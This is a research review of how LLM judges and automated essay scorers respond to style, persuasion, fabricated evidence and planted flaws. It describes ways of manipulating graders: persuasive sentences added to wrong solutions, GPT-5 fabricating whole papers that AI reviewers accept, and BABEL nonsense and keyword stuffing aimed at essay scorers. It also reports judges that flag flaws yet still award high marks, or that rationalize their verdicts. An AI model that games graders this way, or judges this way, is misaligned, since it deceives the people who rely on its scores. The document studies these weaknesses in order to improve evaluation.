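A perfect judge would have an SBI of 0 and an SRR and AWR of 1. Four general-purpose models averaged an SBI of 0.566, an SRR of 0.504 and an AWR of 0.554. Ties count as failures in both SRR and AWR, so an SRR of about 0.5 doesn't necessarily mean the models were guessing, and some of the 45% of pairs that count as failures in AWR may have been ties rather than wins for the showy version.

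The SBI ignores the direction of a change, so a judge that marks grand language down and one that marks it up can get the same result. Random variation in the scores also raises the SBI. The paper doesn't give the rating scale, so it's hard to say how serious a shift of 0.566 is.

Clarity scores moved most, by 1.185, followed by feasibility scores, by 0.702. If the five dimensions count equally, the other three moved by about 0.31 on average. A change in style can make an idea clearer or harder to follow, so a good judge should change its clarity scores to some extent. The shift in feasibility scores is more worrying, because confident wording doesn't make an experiment easier to run.

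Even small shifts can matter when people use the scores to pick winners. Among the 600 ideas, restyling changed 4.6% of the places in the top five and 15.9% of the places in the top thirty.

A low SBI can also be a bad sign. OpenReviewer, a model trained to review papers, had an SBI of 0.078 when it judged the ideas alongside a fixed set of abstracts, but its SRR and AWR were both zero. It apparently gave almost everything the same score. The general-purpose judges showed a milder version of this problem. When they received abstracts chosen for each idea, their average SBI fell from 0.73 to 0.32, but their SRR also fell, from 0.54 to 0.44.

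### A module that describes the style

As a remedy, Ji and colleagues trained a small model, the SciStyleExtractor, to describe the style of each idea before the judge scores it. The description covers the kind of style the text uses, how far it departs from neutral writing, and what the judge should not reward. During training, a "teacher" judge received the ideal description and a "student" judge received the extractor's. They left the judge itself unchanged and trained the extractor to write descriptions that brought the student's scores close to the teacher's.

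The table gives each judge's results without and with the extractor, averaged over three settings with different background literature.

| Judge | SBI (lower is better) | SRR | AWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.64 → 0.38 | 0.80 → 0.89 | 0.90 → 0.95 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.98 → 0.62 | 0.14 → 0.57 | 0.12 → 0.94 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.28 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.88 | 0.57 → 0.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.37 → 0.49 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.63 → 0.83 |
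| Average | 0.566 → 0.501 | 0.504 → 0.759 | 0.554 → 0.899 |

The extractor clearly helped judges respond to substance but did little to reduce their sensitivity to style. The two larger judges became more sensitive to it. Without Llama-3.1-8B, an old and small model that did very badly by itself, the average SBI rises slightly, from 0.43 to 0.46. Rankings also became less stable, shifting by an average of 2.8 places instead of 2.1, although some of that movement is desirable because a flawed version should drop.

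It isn't obvious why a description of style makes a judge so much better at spotting weak substance. The extractor may have learned to recognize how DeepSeek-V3 writes a hollow or flawed idea. Hassell and colleagues found that detection rates depend on which model wrote the flaws, so testing with flaws written by another model could help show whether this is the reason.

Simpler approaches did worse. Prompting judges to consider the influence of style before scoring gave averages of 0.581, 0.551 and 0.571, almost the same as without the instruction. Descriptions from a strong general model raised the AWR to 0.853 but also raised the SBI to 0.999, so judges seem to have over-corrected and penalized style itself.

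### Persuasive phrases in wrong solutions

A writer can also address the judge directly. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write solutions with deliberate errors for up to 540 problems from six mathematics benchmarks, then added persuasive sentences to them. Fourteen judges scored the solutions from 0 to 5. The added sentences didn't change the mathematics, so they should not have raised any score.

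The table covers the four judges with the most detailed results (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and two Qwen 2.5 models), which makes 24 combinations of judge and benchmark for each technique. The researchers reported the average rise only for combinations where the score rose. The last column, calculated from their results, also includes the falls.

| Technique | What the added sentence does | Score rose, of 24 | Average rise when it rose | Average change overall |
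|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Says the judge has approved such reasoning before | 22 | 3.55% | +3.2% |
| Reciprocity | Asks for the writer's effort to be reflected in the mark | 23 | 2.34% | +2.2% |
| Identity | Says a logical model will naturally agree | 20 | 2.33% | +1.8% |
| Authority | Says an expert has checked the solution | 18 | 2.49% | +1.5% |
| Flattery | Praises the judge's expertise | 16 | 1.21% | +0.4% |
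| Majority | Says that most people agree | 11 | 1.41% | −0.7% |
| Pity | Mentions difficult circumstances | 7 | 0.89% | −1.0% |

These effects are small. Adding one persuasive sentence raised scores by at most 8%, when GPT-3.5's average went from 3.88 to 4.19. Combining two techniques raised one judge's scores by up to 10.6%. The scores before any persuasion are more alarming. GPT-4o already gave the wrong solutions 2.6 to 3.3 out of 5, and GPT-3.5 gave them 3.9 to 4.4. Some partial credit may be fair, but the judges' failure to penalize errors raised the scores far more than persuasion did.

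Results from four judges tested by Hwang and colleagues give some reason to think that stronger models resist manipulation better, although the researchers concluded that larger models are no safer. Scores rose in more cases with Llama 3.1 70B than with the 8B version, and in more with GPT-4o than with GPT-4o mini. But counting rises treats even a 0.1% increase as a successful manipulation and ignores how far scores fell in other cases. With the falls included, the average change was +2.4% for GPT-3.5, +1.5% for Qwen 2.5 14B, +1.1% for Qwen 2.5 72B and −0.7% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o's average score fell in 28 of 42 cases, including all six in which the solution claimed majority support, so it may have been penalizing the manipulation.

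The experiment also lacks a neutral sentence of similar length as a control, so some of the change could come from adding any text at all. Telling Qwen 2.5 14B to ignore persuasion reduced the effect of some techniques but not others. Asking the judge to reason step by step tended to increase the effect, because the judge used the persuasive language in its own justification.

### Explanation or rhetoric?

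Hwang and colleagues' wrong solutions already came with a worked argument, which may have done more to raise their marks than the added sentences did. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of such arguments in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. Their 14 judges looked at an image, such as a medical scan or a chart, and decided whether an answer to a question about it was right. Each of the 96 wrong and 84 right answers came with no explanation, an ordinary justification, step-by-step reasoning, or an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques.

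| Explanation | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% | 0.60 |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% | 0.59 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% | 0.58 |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% | 0.59 |

Explanations made the judges readier to accept any answer, right or wrong, but hardly changed how well they told the two apart. Cai and colleagues confirmed this with signal detection theory, which separates a judge's general willingness to accept from its ability to discriminate:

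criterion = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

discriminability = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. With explanations, the criterion fell by 0.39 to 0.45, meaning judges accepted more readily. Discriminability rose by 0.04 to 0.09, too little to distinguish from no change.

The amount of rhetoric made no difference. Three language models rated how rhetorical the persuasive arguments were, and across the 41 techniques that rating had a correlation of 0.00 with the fall in rejections. When the writer had seen the image, arguments based on threats, which were rated the most rhetorical, reduced rejections of wrong answers by 15.2 points, and arguments packed with information, which were rated the least rhetorical, reduced them by 14.4 points.

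An explanation had to fit the answer to persuade the judges. Generic text with no specific support made them slightly less accepting, and explanations borrowed from other questions made all 14 judges much less accepting. This suggests that the judges read the explanations but often accepted them without checking them properly against the image. This happened even on easy questions, which the judges could answer themselves 93% of the time. On those questions, they rejected 84% of wrong answers presented without an explanation and 77% of those presented with a persuasive one.

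Two of the six proprietary judges were exceptions and rejected more wrong answers when an ordinary explanation came with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rejection rate rose from 61.5% to 67.7%, and GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 28.1% to 38.5%. But Luna accepted more wrong answers with explanations on another set of images, so its resistance may not be general.

The experiment supports the claim that adding rhetoric to a plausible explanation misleads judges no more than the explanation alone. It doesn't show that explanations mislead judges more than rhetoric does, because it never tested rhetoric without an explanation. The rhetoric was also fairly mild, with average ratings between 1.8 and 3.0 out of 5.

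The evidence from text supports this. The phrases Hwang and colleagues tested had small effects when added to solutions that already contained reasoning, and Wan and colleagues' false evidence became much more convincing once a model removed its conflicts with known facts. This suggests that the school essay's neat but false account of the body clock is more likely to fool a judge than a passionate appeal for tired teenagers. A direct test would compare verdicts on the same false claim when it comes with an explanation, an appeal, both or neither.

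### When style should count

Whether these effects are faults depends on what the judge is asked to assess. A teacher marking an essay for clarity should reward clear writing, but someone checking its facts should not. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines a neutral edit with this in mind. Making a text more formal is neutral if the judge has to decide whether its claims go beyond the evidence, but not if the judge has to assess its tone.

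Researchers disagree about what counts as style. Ji and colleagues treat greater certainty as a change of style only, and their human annotators thought that 90% of the overconfident versions they checked were as good as the originals. For Chen and colleagues, a writer who changes "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves" has made a different claim, which needs stronger evidence. If Chen and colleagues are right, a judge should mark down the overconfident version of an idea, and the SBI is wrong to count that as bias.

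Chen and colleagues' seven judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of neutral edits, but changed it after only 31.9% of edits that altered what a claim asserted. They were better at noticing edits that broadened a claim than edits that made it more certain. Their main weakness was missing changes in substance, and they would have scored very well on a test of style bias alone.

A test can also overstate a judge's preference for style if restyling an answer makes it worse. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested eight decision models, which are cheap judges that return a probability and no text. When the better of two answers was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, a typical model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%. But both answers were factually correct, and the "better" one was only clearer and more coherent. An angry rewrite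 may have lost some of that clarity, in which case the other answer deserved to win. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't affect their quality, so it shouldn't change the verdict. All eight decision models changed verdicts after a swap, while the study's five language-model judges from 2026 hardly ever did.

In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five AI judges preferred answers with headings, bold type and lists to plain prose with the same content. On 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73 to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. The sample is small, but the judges seem to favor formatting far more than its help to readers would justify.

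People also respond to style, however. On Chatbot Arena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two chatbot answers, LMSYS (2024) statistically adjusted for length, headings, bold type and lists. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini dropped below most leading models in Arena's ranking and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Chen and colleagues found that a program that uses only surface features can reproduce 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, the chatbot test. These results could mean that style influenced the voters or that better answers also tend to look better.

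If better answers do look better, a judge that can't check the facts has some reason to use style as a clue. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70% of polished essays are factually sound and 50% of clumsy ones are. If each polished essay is paired with a clumsy one at random, only the polished essay is sound in 0.7 × 0.5 = 35% of pairs, and only the clumsy one is sound in 0.3 × 0.5 = 15%. Among the pairs with exactly one sound essay, a judge that always chose the polished essay would be right 70% of the time (35 out of every 50) without knowing any of the facts.

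A judge that treats polish as a sign of care still rules against the pupil who checked everything but writes badly. Polish also stops being a useful sign if every pupil can have a chatbot rewrite an essay, because careless work then becomes as polished as careful work, and the judge's accuracy falls from 70% towards 50%.

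## Why does a judge notice a flaw and still give a high mark?

To mark a text down for a flaw, a judge has to find the flaw, decide how much it matters and turn that decision into a number. Doddapaneni and colleagues' judges sometimes managed only the first step. Other high marks are harder to interpret, because the automatic reviewers that didn't react to broken logic may never have noticed it, and the self-critic that excused a fake citation had instructions to look only for bias. The clearest evidence comes from experiments in which the same judge writes both the warning and the mark.

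### Reviewers that doubt a paper and accept it

*BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) had GPT-5 write machine-learning papers without running any experiments. GPT-5 invented the results, drew figures and tables from them, and wrote them up as conference submissions. It produced about 100 papers with each of five tricks, and another 100 that combined all five.

Three OpenAI models, o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, reviewed every paper, and the researchers averaged their overall scores. The researchers had first set two acceptance thresholds by having the same models review 200 real submissions to the ICLR 2025 conference. The stricter threshold, 7, came closest to reproducing the conference's acceptance rate of 31.7%. At the looser one, 6.67, a real paper had at least an even chance of having been accepted. GPT-5 then read the reviews and recorded whether each one raised a concern about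 the paper's integrity.

| What the invented papers did | Accepted, stricter threshold | Accepted, looser threshold | At least one reviewer raised a concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimed very large improvements | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Compared the method only with convenient rivals | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Added precise but empty statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polished the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
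| Hid a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| All of these | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

The rates depend a good deal on the threshold. Three whole-number scores average 7 if they total 21 and 6.67 if they total 20, so one extra point from one reviewer accounts for the whole difference between the two columns.

High acceptance could mean that the reviewers missed the flaws, since they saw only the text and invented results can look just like real ones. The next table therefore covers only the papers about which a reviewer had raised a concern. Its counts are calculated from percentages published by Jiang and colleagues, so they may be slightly off.

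| Reviewer | Papers it raised a concern about | Of those, given an acceptance-level score | Range across the six groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | about 179 | about 61 (34%) | 26–52% |
| o4-mini | about 27 | about 22 (81%) | 50–100% |
| GPT-4.1 | about 22 | about 11 (50%) | 0–75% |

The extreme percentages are based on very few papers. o4-mini accepted 100% of the papers it raised concerns about in three groups, but those groups contained only about four, two and five such papers. GPT-4.1's 0% comes from a single paper. o3's figures are more reliable, and it rejected about two thirds of the papers it raised concerns about. Jiang and colleagues don't report how often each model accepted papers it raised no concerns about, so it's unclear how much a concern lowered the score.

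### More warnings and more acceptances

To address this, the researchers added an integrity check to the review. Each reviewer had to label the paper as either supported or at risk of fabrication, and quote its evidence. They tested this on 50 real ICLR papers and 50 invented ones. The share of papers that drew a concern from at least one reviewer rose from 57% to 86%. Acceptance also rose, from 28% to 44% at the stricter threshold and from 37% to 58% at the looser one.

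The acceptance rates cover real and invented papers together, and Jiang and colleagues don't give separate rates. If most of the newly accepted papers were real, the remedy may have done some good. But the extra warnings were clearly poorly targeted. Only 50 of the 100 papers were invented, so if 86 drew a concern, at least 36 of those were real. Nearly all the new concerns came from o3, while GPT-4.1 stopped raising any.

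The researchers also tried dropping the review and asking only for the label.

| Reviewer | Task | Invented papers flagged | Real papers flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Review with check | 81.6% | 44.9% | 0.68 |
| o3 | Check only | 98.0% | 84.0% | 0.57 |
| o4-mini | Review with check | 0% | 8.0% | 0.46 |
| o4-mini | Check only | 64.0% | 74.0% | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1 | Review with check | 0% | 0% | 0.50 |
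| GPT-4.1 | Check only | 24.0% | 12.0% | 0.56 |

A warning this unreliable arguably shouldn't change a mark much. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 papers are invented. Even with its better label, o3 would flag about 41 of those and 427 of the 950 real ones, so a flagged paper would have only a 9% chance of being invented. A reviewer that voices a suspicion and then scores the paper on its apparent merits could therefore be acting sensibly. This defence fails if the judge can confirm the flaw from the material it was given.

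### A critical finding next to a good score

Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *The Last Human-Written Paper*, tested an auditor that could notice a flaw and still give a high mark. They want researchers to publish a package of linked files instead of the usual paper, with separate records of the claims, experiments, code and abandoned ideas. The auditor, an AI agent built on Anthropic's software, reads the package and lists its findings with a severity for each. It also scores six qualities from 1 to 5 and gives an overall grade.

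The researchers planted five flaws in each of 23 packages. One of the five, which they call a leak, was a claim recommending an approach that the package's own records marked as a dead end. The auditor could confirm this contradiction by comparing two files. It found all 23 leaks and rated 22 of them critical.

Under the rubric, a package should score 1 on the relevant quality if its records contradict its claims, and 2 if they are merely formulaic. The auditor gave a 3 or a 4 in all 22 cases. For 17 of the 23 packages, it also rounded up the average of its six scores just enough to reach the grade "Accept".

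The auditor also caught every claim that cited a non-existent experiment, every claim inflated far beyond its evidence, and 21 of 23 claims that were missing their original statement of what would disprove them. It caught only 5 of 23 experiments listed as testing a non-existent claim, apparently because it went through the claims but never checked the experiments separately. The test included no undamaged packages, so it could not measure the false-positive rate.

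### The same gap in newer models

The three reviewers in *BadScientist* date from 2025, but the gap persists in newer models. In *PaperAnchor*, Nguyen and Bagci (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on 60 recent research papers. They changed five numbers in each paper's text to contradict the rest of the paper, then asked for a review with a score from 0 to 100. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong numbers in their summary, weaknesses or questions, but the average score fell by less than 3.5 points. For Haiku and Sonnet, that drop is smaller than the difference between two reviews of the same unaltered paper.

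The nine in ten is an upper limit on how often reviews noticed the wrong number, because a review that repeated it in the summary as one of the paper's findings would also count. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* shows how much such a measure can overstate what a judge catches. When any complaint about a faulty answer counted as a catch, one model caught 62% of the faults and another 76%. When the judge also had to give the right reason, the figures fell to 33% and 24%. Those lower figures are uncertain too, since a human checker agreed with the stricter scoring on only 35 of 50 replies.

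Also in Nguyen and Bagci's study, an AI writer revised 24 papers containing planted errors. It removed all the errors when it had an automatic check on the numbers, but left about three per paper without one. A fresh reviewer gave both sets an average of about 27 out of 100. Keeping only the revisions that raised the score would therefore have done little to get the numbers corrected.

### An overall impression

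One explanation is that the judge forms an overall impression first and fits the separate scores to it, as GPT-4o may have done in Feuer and colleagues' study. Liu and colleagues' auditor also behaved as if it had chosen a grade in advance, because its arithmetic errors produced scores just above the acceptance threshold more often than random errors would.

A favourable impression may also soften the criticism. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compares human and AI assessments of academic articles. In several cases where the human gave a low score, the AI reviews mentioned limits in the same areas (significance and methods) but used a more positive tone and did not give a low score. In one case, ChatGPT-4o advised the researchers on how to improve their rigour but still gave the article the highest score.

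This evidence is only suggestive, because a good text should score well on several criteria at once. A better test would have separate copies of the judge score one criterion each, without seeing the others' scores. If the score for evidence fell much further than it does when one judge scores every criterion together, the judge's overall impression had been inflating it.

### Scores that hardly move

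A judge may also use so little of the scale that no flaw can change the mark much. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (Alharbi, 2026) tested two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, as reviewers of 165 submissions to ICLR 2026. Human reviewers gave the clear rejects an average of 3.4, the borderline papers 5.4 and the clear accepts 6.8. The models, when shown only the text, gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2. Poor detection made this worse, as the models found only 12% of planted errors with an ordinary prompt and 22% when told to cross-check the paper.

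Nguyen and Bagci ran into the same problem. In a pilot with a scale of 1 to 10, Haiku and Sonnet gave most papers a 4, and removing the experiments barely changed that. On the 0-to-100 scale, deleting the experiments section and every table lowered a paper's score by about 6 points with Opus, 2.5 with Sonnet and not at all with Haiku. Since removing all the evidence had so little effect, a small penalty for five wrong numbers is a poor measure of how seriously the judge took them. The researchers had decided beforehand that a judge's results would count only if this deletion lowered the score by at least 10 points, so by their own rule the main comparison, between wrong and missing numbers, was inconclusive.

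The same kind of error mattered much more in a pairwise pilot, where judges saw the original and the altered paper together and preferred the original in 88 to 94% of pairs. They could check the altered paper against the correct numbers, which made the errors easier to find, and they didn't have to decide how many points an error was worth.

A judge that uses a narrow range of marks isn't necessarily generous. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), AI judges placed texts below the human raters' level, possibly because they were reluctant to award the top levels. *RUMBA* (2026), a Russian-language benchmark, describes a judge that leaned towards strictness and whose reasoning was often plausible when its final verdict didn't match. So a mark can also be lower than the judge's own comments justify.

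### A different view of how serious the flaw is

Some judges may lower the mark for an error, but by less than a human would. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) had four models mark 224 real answers from high-school maths exams, using a rubric for each problem and analysing the student's steps before giving a score. Gemini 3 Pro still differed from the expert's mark by two points or more on 28.7% of the answers. Two human markers never differed by that much on a sample of 50.

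Mao and colleagues examined 64 of Gemini's large disagreements. In 26 of them, the main problem was how severely to penalize an error, and Gemini often gave partial credit for reasoning that wasn't there. In another 20, it was too lenient about logical gaps, such as a missing condition. They describe its approach as a "roughly correct" heuristic. Clearer instructions about how much to deduct for an error may improve a judge like this more than help with finding errors would.

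### Reasons that don't drive the score

A model can choose a verdict and then write reasons to justify it, though people usually assume that a judge's written reasons led to its mark. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, call this rationalization. In their study, five small open models compared pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older kind of program.

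Even when a false label didn't change the verdict, the models rewrote their explanations. The explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (as different as possible), but the size of this change is doubtful because the same measure gave 0.08 to 0.28 in the study's other tests. The rewritten explanations leaned towards the label in only roughly 25 to 43% of cases with two of the models, and in 10% or fewer with the other three.

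In another test, the judges gave a verdict with the labels swapped and then learned the true labels. They changed their verdict 76 to 85% of the time. The rate was almost the same, 76 to 82%, when they first worked through a list of criteria. It fell to between 5 and 22% when they had to write notes with quotations before scoring, couldn't edit the notes afterwards, and had to base their scores on the notes alone.

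Judges with locked notes called most of these pairs a tie, so they had fewer verdicts to revise. But judges with only the list of criteria also called most pairs a tie before they saw the labels, and they still changed their minds after seeing them, so locking the notes probably helped. No judges were asked to reconsider without seeing the labels, so being asked again may by itself have caused some of the changes. The study also reports no confidence intervals. Because none of the summaries contained a planted flaw, it is only indirect evidence about the gap between what judges find and the marks they give.

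The order of the answer partly explains why a judge can notice a flaw and still give a high mark. A language model writes one word after another, and the basic prompt in this study asked for the verdict before the explanation, so the explanation could not have influenced the verdict. Asking for the reasons first doesn't solve the problem, though. Nguyen and Bagci's reviewers had to list weaknesses and questions before giving the overall score, and the wrong numbers still lowered it only slightly.

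### Letting a rule set the mark

Liu and colleagues propose having the model only list its findings, with a fixed rule computing the verdict from that list. They didn't test this, but a rule that gave a score of 1 for any critical contradiction would have changed all 22 of the auditor's 3s and 4s in their leaks to 1s.

The essay on school start times shows the difference. Suppose its only flaw is the invented study by Harmon and Ellery, and the judge gives marks out of ten for four equally weighted criteria. The numbers are invented. In the second column, the judge mentions the fake study but lets its good impression carry over to the evidence score. In the third, it marks the evidence down severely. The rule says that an essay can't score above 4 if a central source is invented:

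mark = the smaller of the average and the cap

| | Same essay with a real study | Fake study noted, good impression kept | Fake study marked down severely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Evidence | 8 | 7 | 2 |
| Structure | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Language | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Average | 8.5 | 8.25 | 7 |
| Mark under the rule | 8.5 | 4 | 4 |

Even the severe judge gives the essay an average of 7, because three quarters of the marks come from other criteria. Averaging can therefore hide a serious flaw even when the judge is unbiased. With the cap, the mark also doesn't depend on how generously the judge scored the evidence, as long as the finding is on the list.

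The rule makes false alarms much more harmful. If the judge wrongly decides that a real study is invented, an honest pupil's mark drops from 8.5 to 4, whereas a judge that only criticised the source would have taken off a quarter of a point. CiteTracer, which looks references up in databases, wrongly flagged about 3% of valid ones, and a judge working from memory would probably do worse. A school could reasonably apply the cap only after a person has confirmed that the study doesn't exist.

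Jiang and colleagues recommend something similar for conferences. A paper with an integrity flag would be rejected unless a senior reviewer overrode the flag. If o3's label were used as the flag, 45% of real papers would go to a senior reviewer. The rule also does nothing about flaws the judge misses, such as 18 of the 23 misdirected experiments in Liu and colleagues' test. Someone still has to decide whether a source is central to the essay, which gives a lenient judge another chance to excuse the flaw.

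A gentler option is to give the judge a list of errors before it scores and let it choose the mark. *ErrEval* (2026) does this for exam-style questions written by AI, using a separate model to identify the errors. In one example, the diagnosis lowered an inflated score to match the human one. In another, a correct report of "no error" raised an unfairly low score from 1 to 3. Both examples were selected as illustrations. The judge can still ignore the diagnosis, but a mistaken diagnosis need not halve a pupil's mark.

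## What happens when the text is a student essay?

A judge that gives a flawed essay a high mark may be following its rubric. Graders might not deduct marks for a wrong date in an exam that tests whether pupils can build an argument, but they should in a history exam. Scoring guides differ so much on this that the invented study in the school essay could lose a pupil no marks in one test and many in another.

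### What the mark measures

The GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, includes an essay on a general issue. ETS, which runs the test, tells candidates in its guide *Analyze an Issue Task* that the question has no correct answer and that raters judge how well a candidate develops and supports an argument. Candidates may use examples that are "either real or hypothetical". A hypothetical example is different from a fake study presented as real, but the guide doesn't mention false facts.

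A contradiction would probably matter more. Texas State University's *GRE Scoring Guide*, an older guide for raters, reserves the top mark of 6 for a "cogent, well-articulated analysis". An essay that claims attendance rose in every year group and then admits it fell in one is less cogent, whatever the true figures are.

When the SAT, a test for admission to American universities, introduced a 25-minute essay in 2005, its official guide for scorers allowed factual errors that didn't affect the quality of the essay, such as dating the start of the American Revolution to 1842. Les Perelman, a writing teacher at MIT, quoted the guide that year in *New SAT*, an opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times. One sample essay with a perfect score dated the firing on Fort Sumter, which began the American Civil War, more than a year too late. In *How I Gamed the SAT*, also in the Los Angeles Times, a scorer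 described being taught the same rule and told to read each essay once, quickly, and without stopping to analyse it.

History exams are stricter. The scoring guide in College Board's *AP United States History Sample Student Responses and Scoring Commentary Set 2* (2025) covers a timed essay worth seven points. Markers can overlook errors that don't detract from the essay's overall quality, but the history that advances the argument must be accurate. The thesis must be historically defensible, and a student who misinterprets a source document earns no credit for using it.

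Even this guide has no deduction for inventing evidence, because pupils earn each point separately and never lose one. Suppose a pupil supports an argument about wages with a Senate report that never existed. If the essay contains no other evidence from outside the supplied documents, the pupil misses one of the seven points. If it also gives a correct account of sharecropping, that account earns the point, and the invented report may not lower the score unless the marker decides it undermines the argument.

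A judge that ignores Harmon and Ellery's invented study has arguably done its job under the GRE's instructions, but it has failed if it is marking a history, law or science exam. The difference also affects systems that learn from human marks, because a system that perfectly copied raters who followed a guide like the SAT's would give full marks to an essay with a false date.

### Scoring without meaning

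Essay-scoring programs are much older than today's language models. ETS's e-rater, for example, measures features that tend to accompany good writing and adds them up:

score = (weight 1 × feature 1) + (weight 2 × feature 2) + …

Perelman (2020) explains in *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater* that E-Rater estimated vocabulary quality from the length and rarity of the words, and organization and development from the number and length of the paragraphs. Changing "attendance rose" to "attendance fell" would barely change these features, so neither a contradiction nor a false fact could affect the score much.

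Researchers soon looked for ways to fool such programs, as Powers and colleagues did with e-rater in the early 2000s in *Stumping E-Rater*. According to *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026), early attacks on simple scoring models showed that writers could inflate their scores by repeating sentences or whole paragraphs, and that phrases such as "on the other hand" had an outsized effect.

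In 2014, Perelman and three students built the BABEL Generator, a program that turns one to three keywords into pages of grammatical-looking nonsense. One of its essays begins, "Educatee on an assassination will always be a part of mankind." Perelman submitted 38 of these essays to a GRE practice website that scored them with e-rater. All scored at least 4 out of 6, and 16 received a 6. Of those 16, 14 were between 950 and 999 words long, just under the limit.

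ETS researchers later built a warning flag that identifies BABEL essays. Perelman, a long-standing critic of automated scoring, objects that no student could run BABEL during an exam, and that the flag wouldn't catch someone who had memorized rare words and padded the essay. He also points out that a newer version of e-rater still gave BABEL's nonsense essays moderate to high scores. Nearly all the scores were 5s on one task, probably one from the English test TOEFL that asks candidates to compare two sources.

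BABEL shows that e-rater could give a meaningless essay a good score, which is a more basic failure than missing a false statement. It is weak evidence of how a system that responds to meaning would score a sensible essay with one invented statistic.

### False sentences in real essays

Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, came closer to that question. They tested three neural scoring models, which learn from marked essays instead of using a fixed list of features. The essays were American high-school students' answers to eight different questions. All three models were "overstable", meaning that large, harmful changes to an essay hardly affected its score, and "oversensitive", meaning that tiny changes affected it a lot.

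One model's scores changed by less than 1% when the researchers deleted 40% of the words. Shuffling the sentences changed scores by 10% with one model and by 2 to 3% with the other two. About half of the scores that changed went up. Yet adding the three words "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised one model's score for every essay on one question, by an average of half the scale.

The researchers also added false statements to essays, such as that the world is flat. In their example, the score of an essay with a false statement at the beginning rose from 24 to 25 out of 30 with one model and from 21 to 22 with another, and stayed at 18 with the third. Two language-testing experts who compared original and altered essays thought harmful changes like these should lower the score.

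A single example can't show how large the effect is, so the researchers also looked at where the scores came from. They used a method called integrated gradients, which moves in small steps from an empty essay to the full one and adds up how much each word contributes along the way. The contributions sum to the score:

contribution of word 1 + contribution of word 2 + … = score

False statements at the start of an essay contributed positively to its mark. In another essay, no word after roughly the first 30% of the text contributed to one model's mark. If that model processed the school essay in the same way, the contradiction in the last sentence could not have affected the mark. This is a guess, though, because none of the edits in this series was designed to make an essay contradict itself.

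As a defence, Singla and colleagues trained a small language model on normal essays and used it to flag improbable text. It caught nearly all the shuffled essays and BABEL nonsense. They didn't report trying it on the false statements, and it would probably have missed many of them, because "a later start raised grades by 18 per cent" is ordinary English whether or not it is true.

### What language models changed

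Large language models have made several of the old tricks useless, at least in one well-designed system. Walsh and Ivan, who work for the testing company Acuity Insights, examined its own scoring system. Language models check each answer for particular features, and a statistical formula turns these into a score from 1 to 5. The test describes a difficult situation, such as two friends clashing over a group project, and asks students what they would do or what the people involved could have done better. Spelling and style aren't supposed to count.

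The researchers altered 545 answers, averaging 54 words, and had the system score them again. The table shows how the average score changed. Cohen's d expresses a change relative to the spread of the scores, and values around 0.2 are usually considered small.

| Change to the answer | Average score (3.11 before) | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the whole answer | 2.82 | −0.24 |
| Add a sentence naming the skill being tested | 3.09 | −0.01 |
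| Add a summary of the situation | 3.12 | 0.01 |
| Add a stock phrase about being respectful and non-judgmental | 3.28 | 0.16 |
| Randomly alter 30% of the characters | 2.98 | −0.11 |
| Randomly alter 50% of the characters | 1.70 | −1.28 |

Repeating an answer therefore lowered the score slightly, whereas in a study of an earlier neural system cited by Walsh and Ivan, repetition raised scores by 0.93 on a six-point scale. The newer system also heavily penalized off-topic answers, which the researchers created by pairing each answer with the wrong question. BABEL's essays would presumably have scored badly too.

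The study didn't plant false facts or contradictions. The test isn't well suited to false facts, because an answer about how to handle two quarrelling friends contains few claims that could be false. It could include contradictions, though. For example, a student might promise to let the group set the schedule and then impose one two sentences later. Walsh and Ivan found that the system responds to whether an answer addresses the question, which is a real advance on e-rater, but an on-topic answer can still contradict itself.

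### What the rubrics leave out

Most research on essay scoring compares a model's marks with human ones. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026) did this in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, using nearly 40,000 essays from three public collections. They tested five open models, each with short instructions and with a full rubric. They measured agreement with the human marks using quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. Llama 3.1 70B performed best overall, and its agreement with the human marks appears below.

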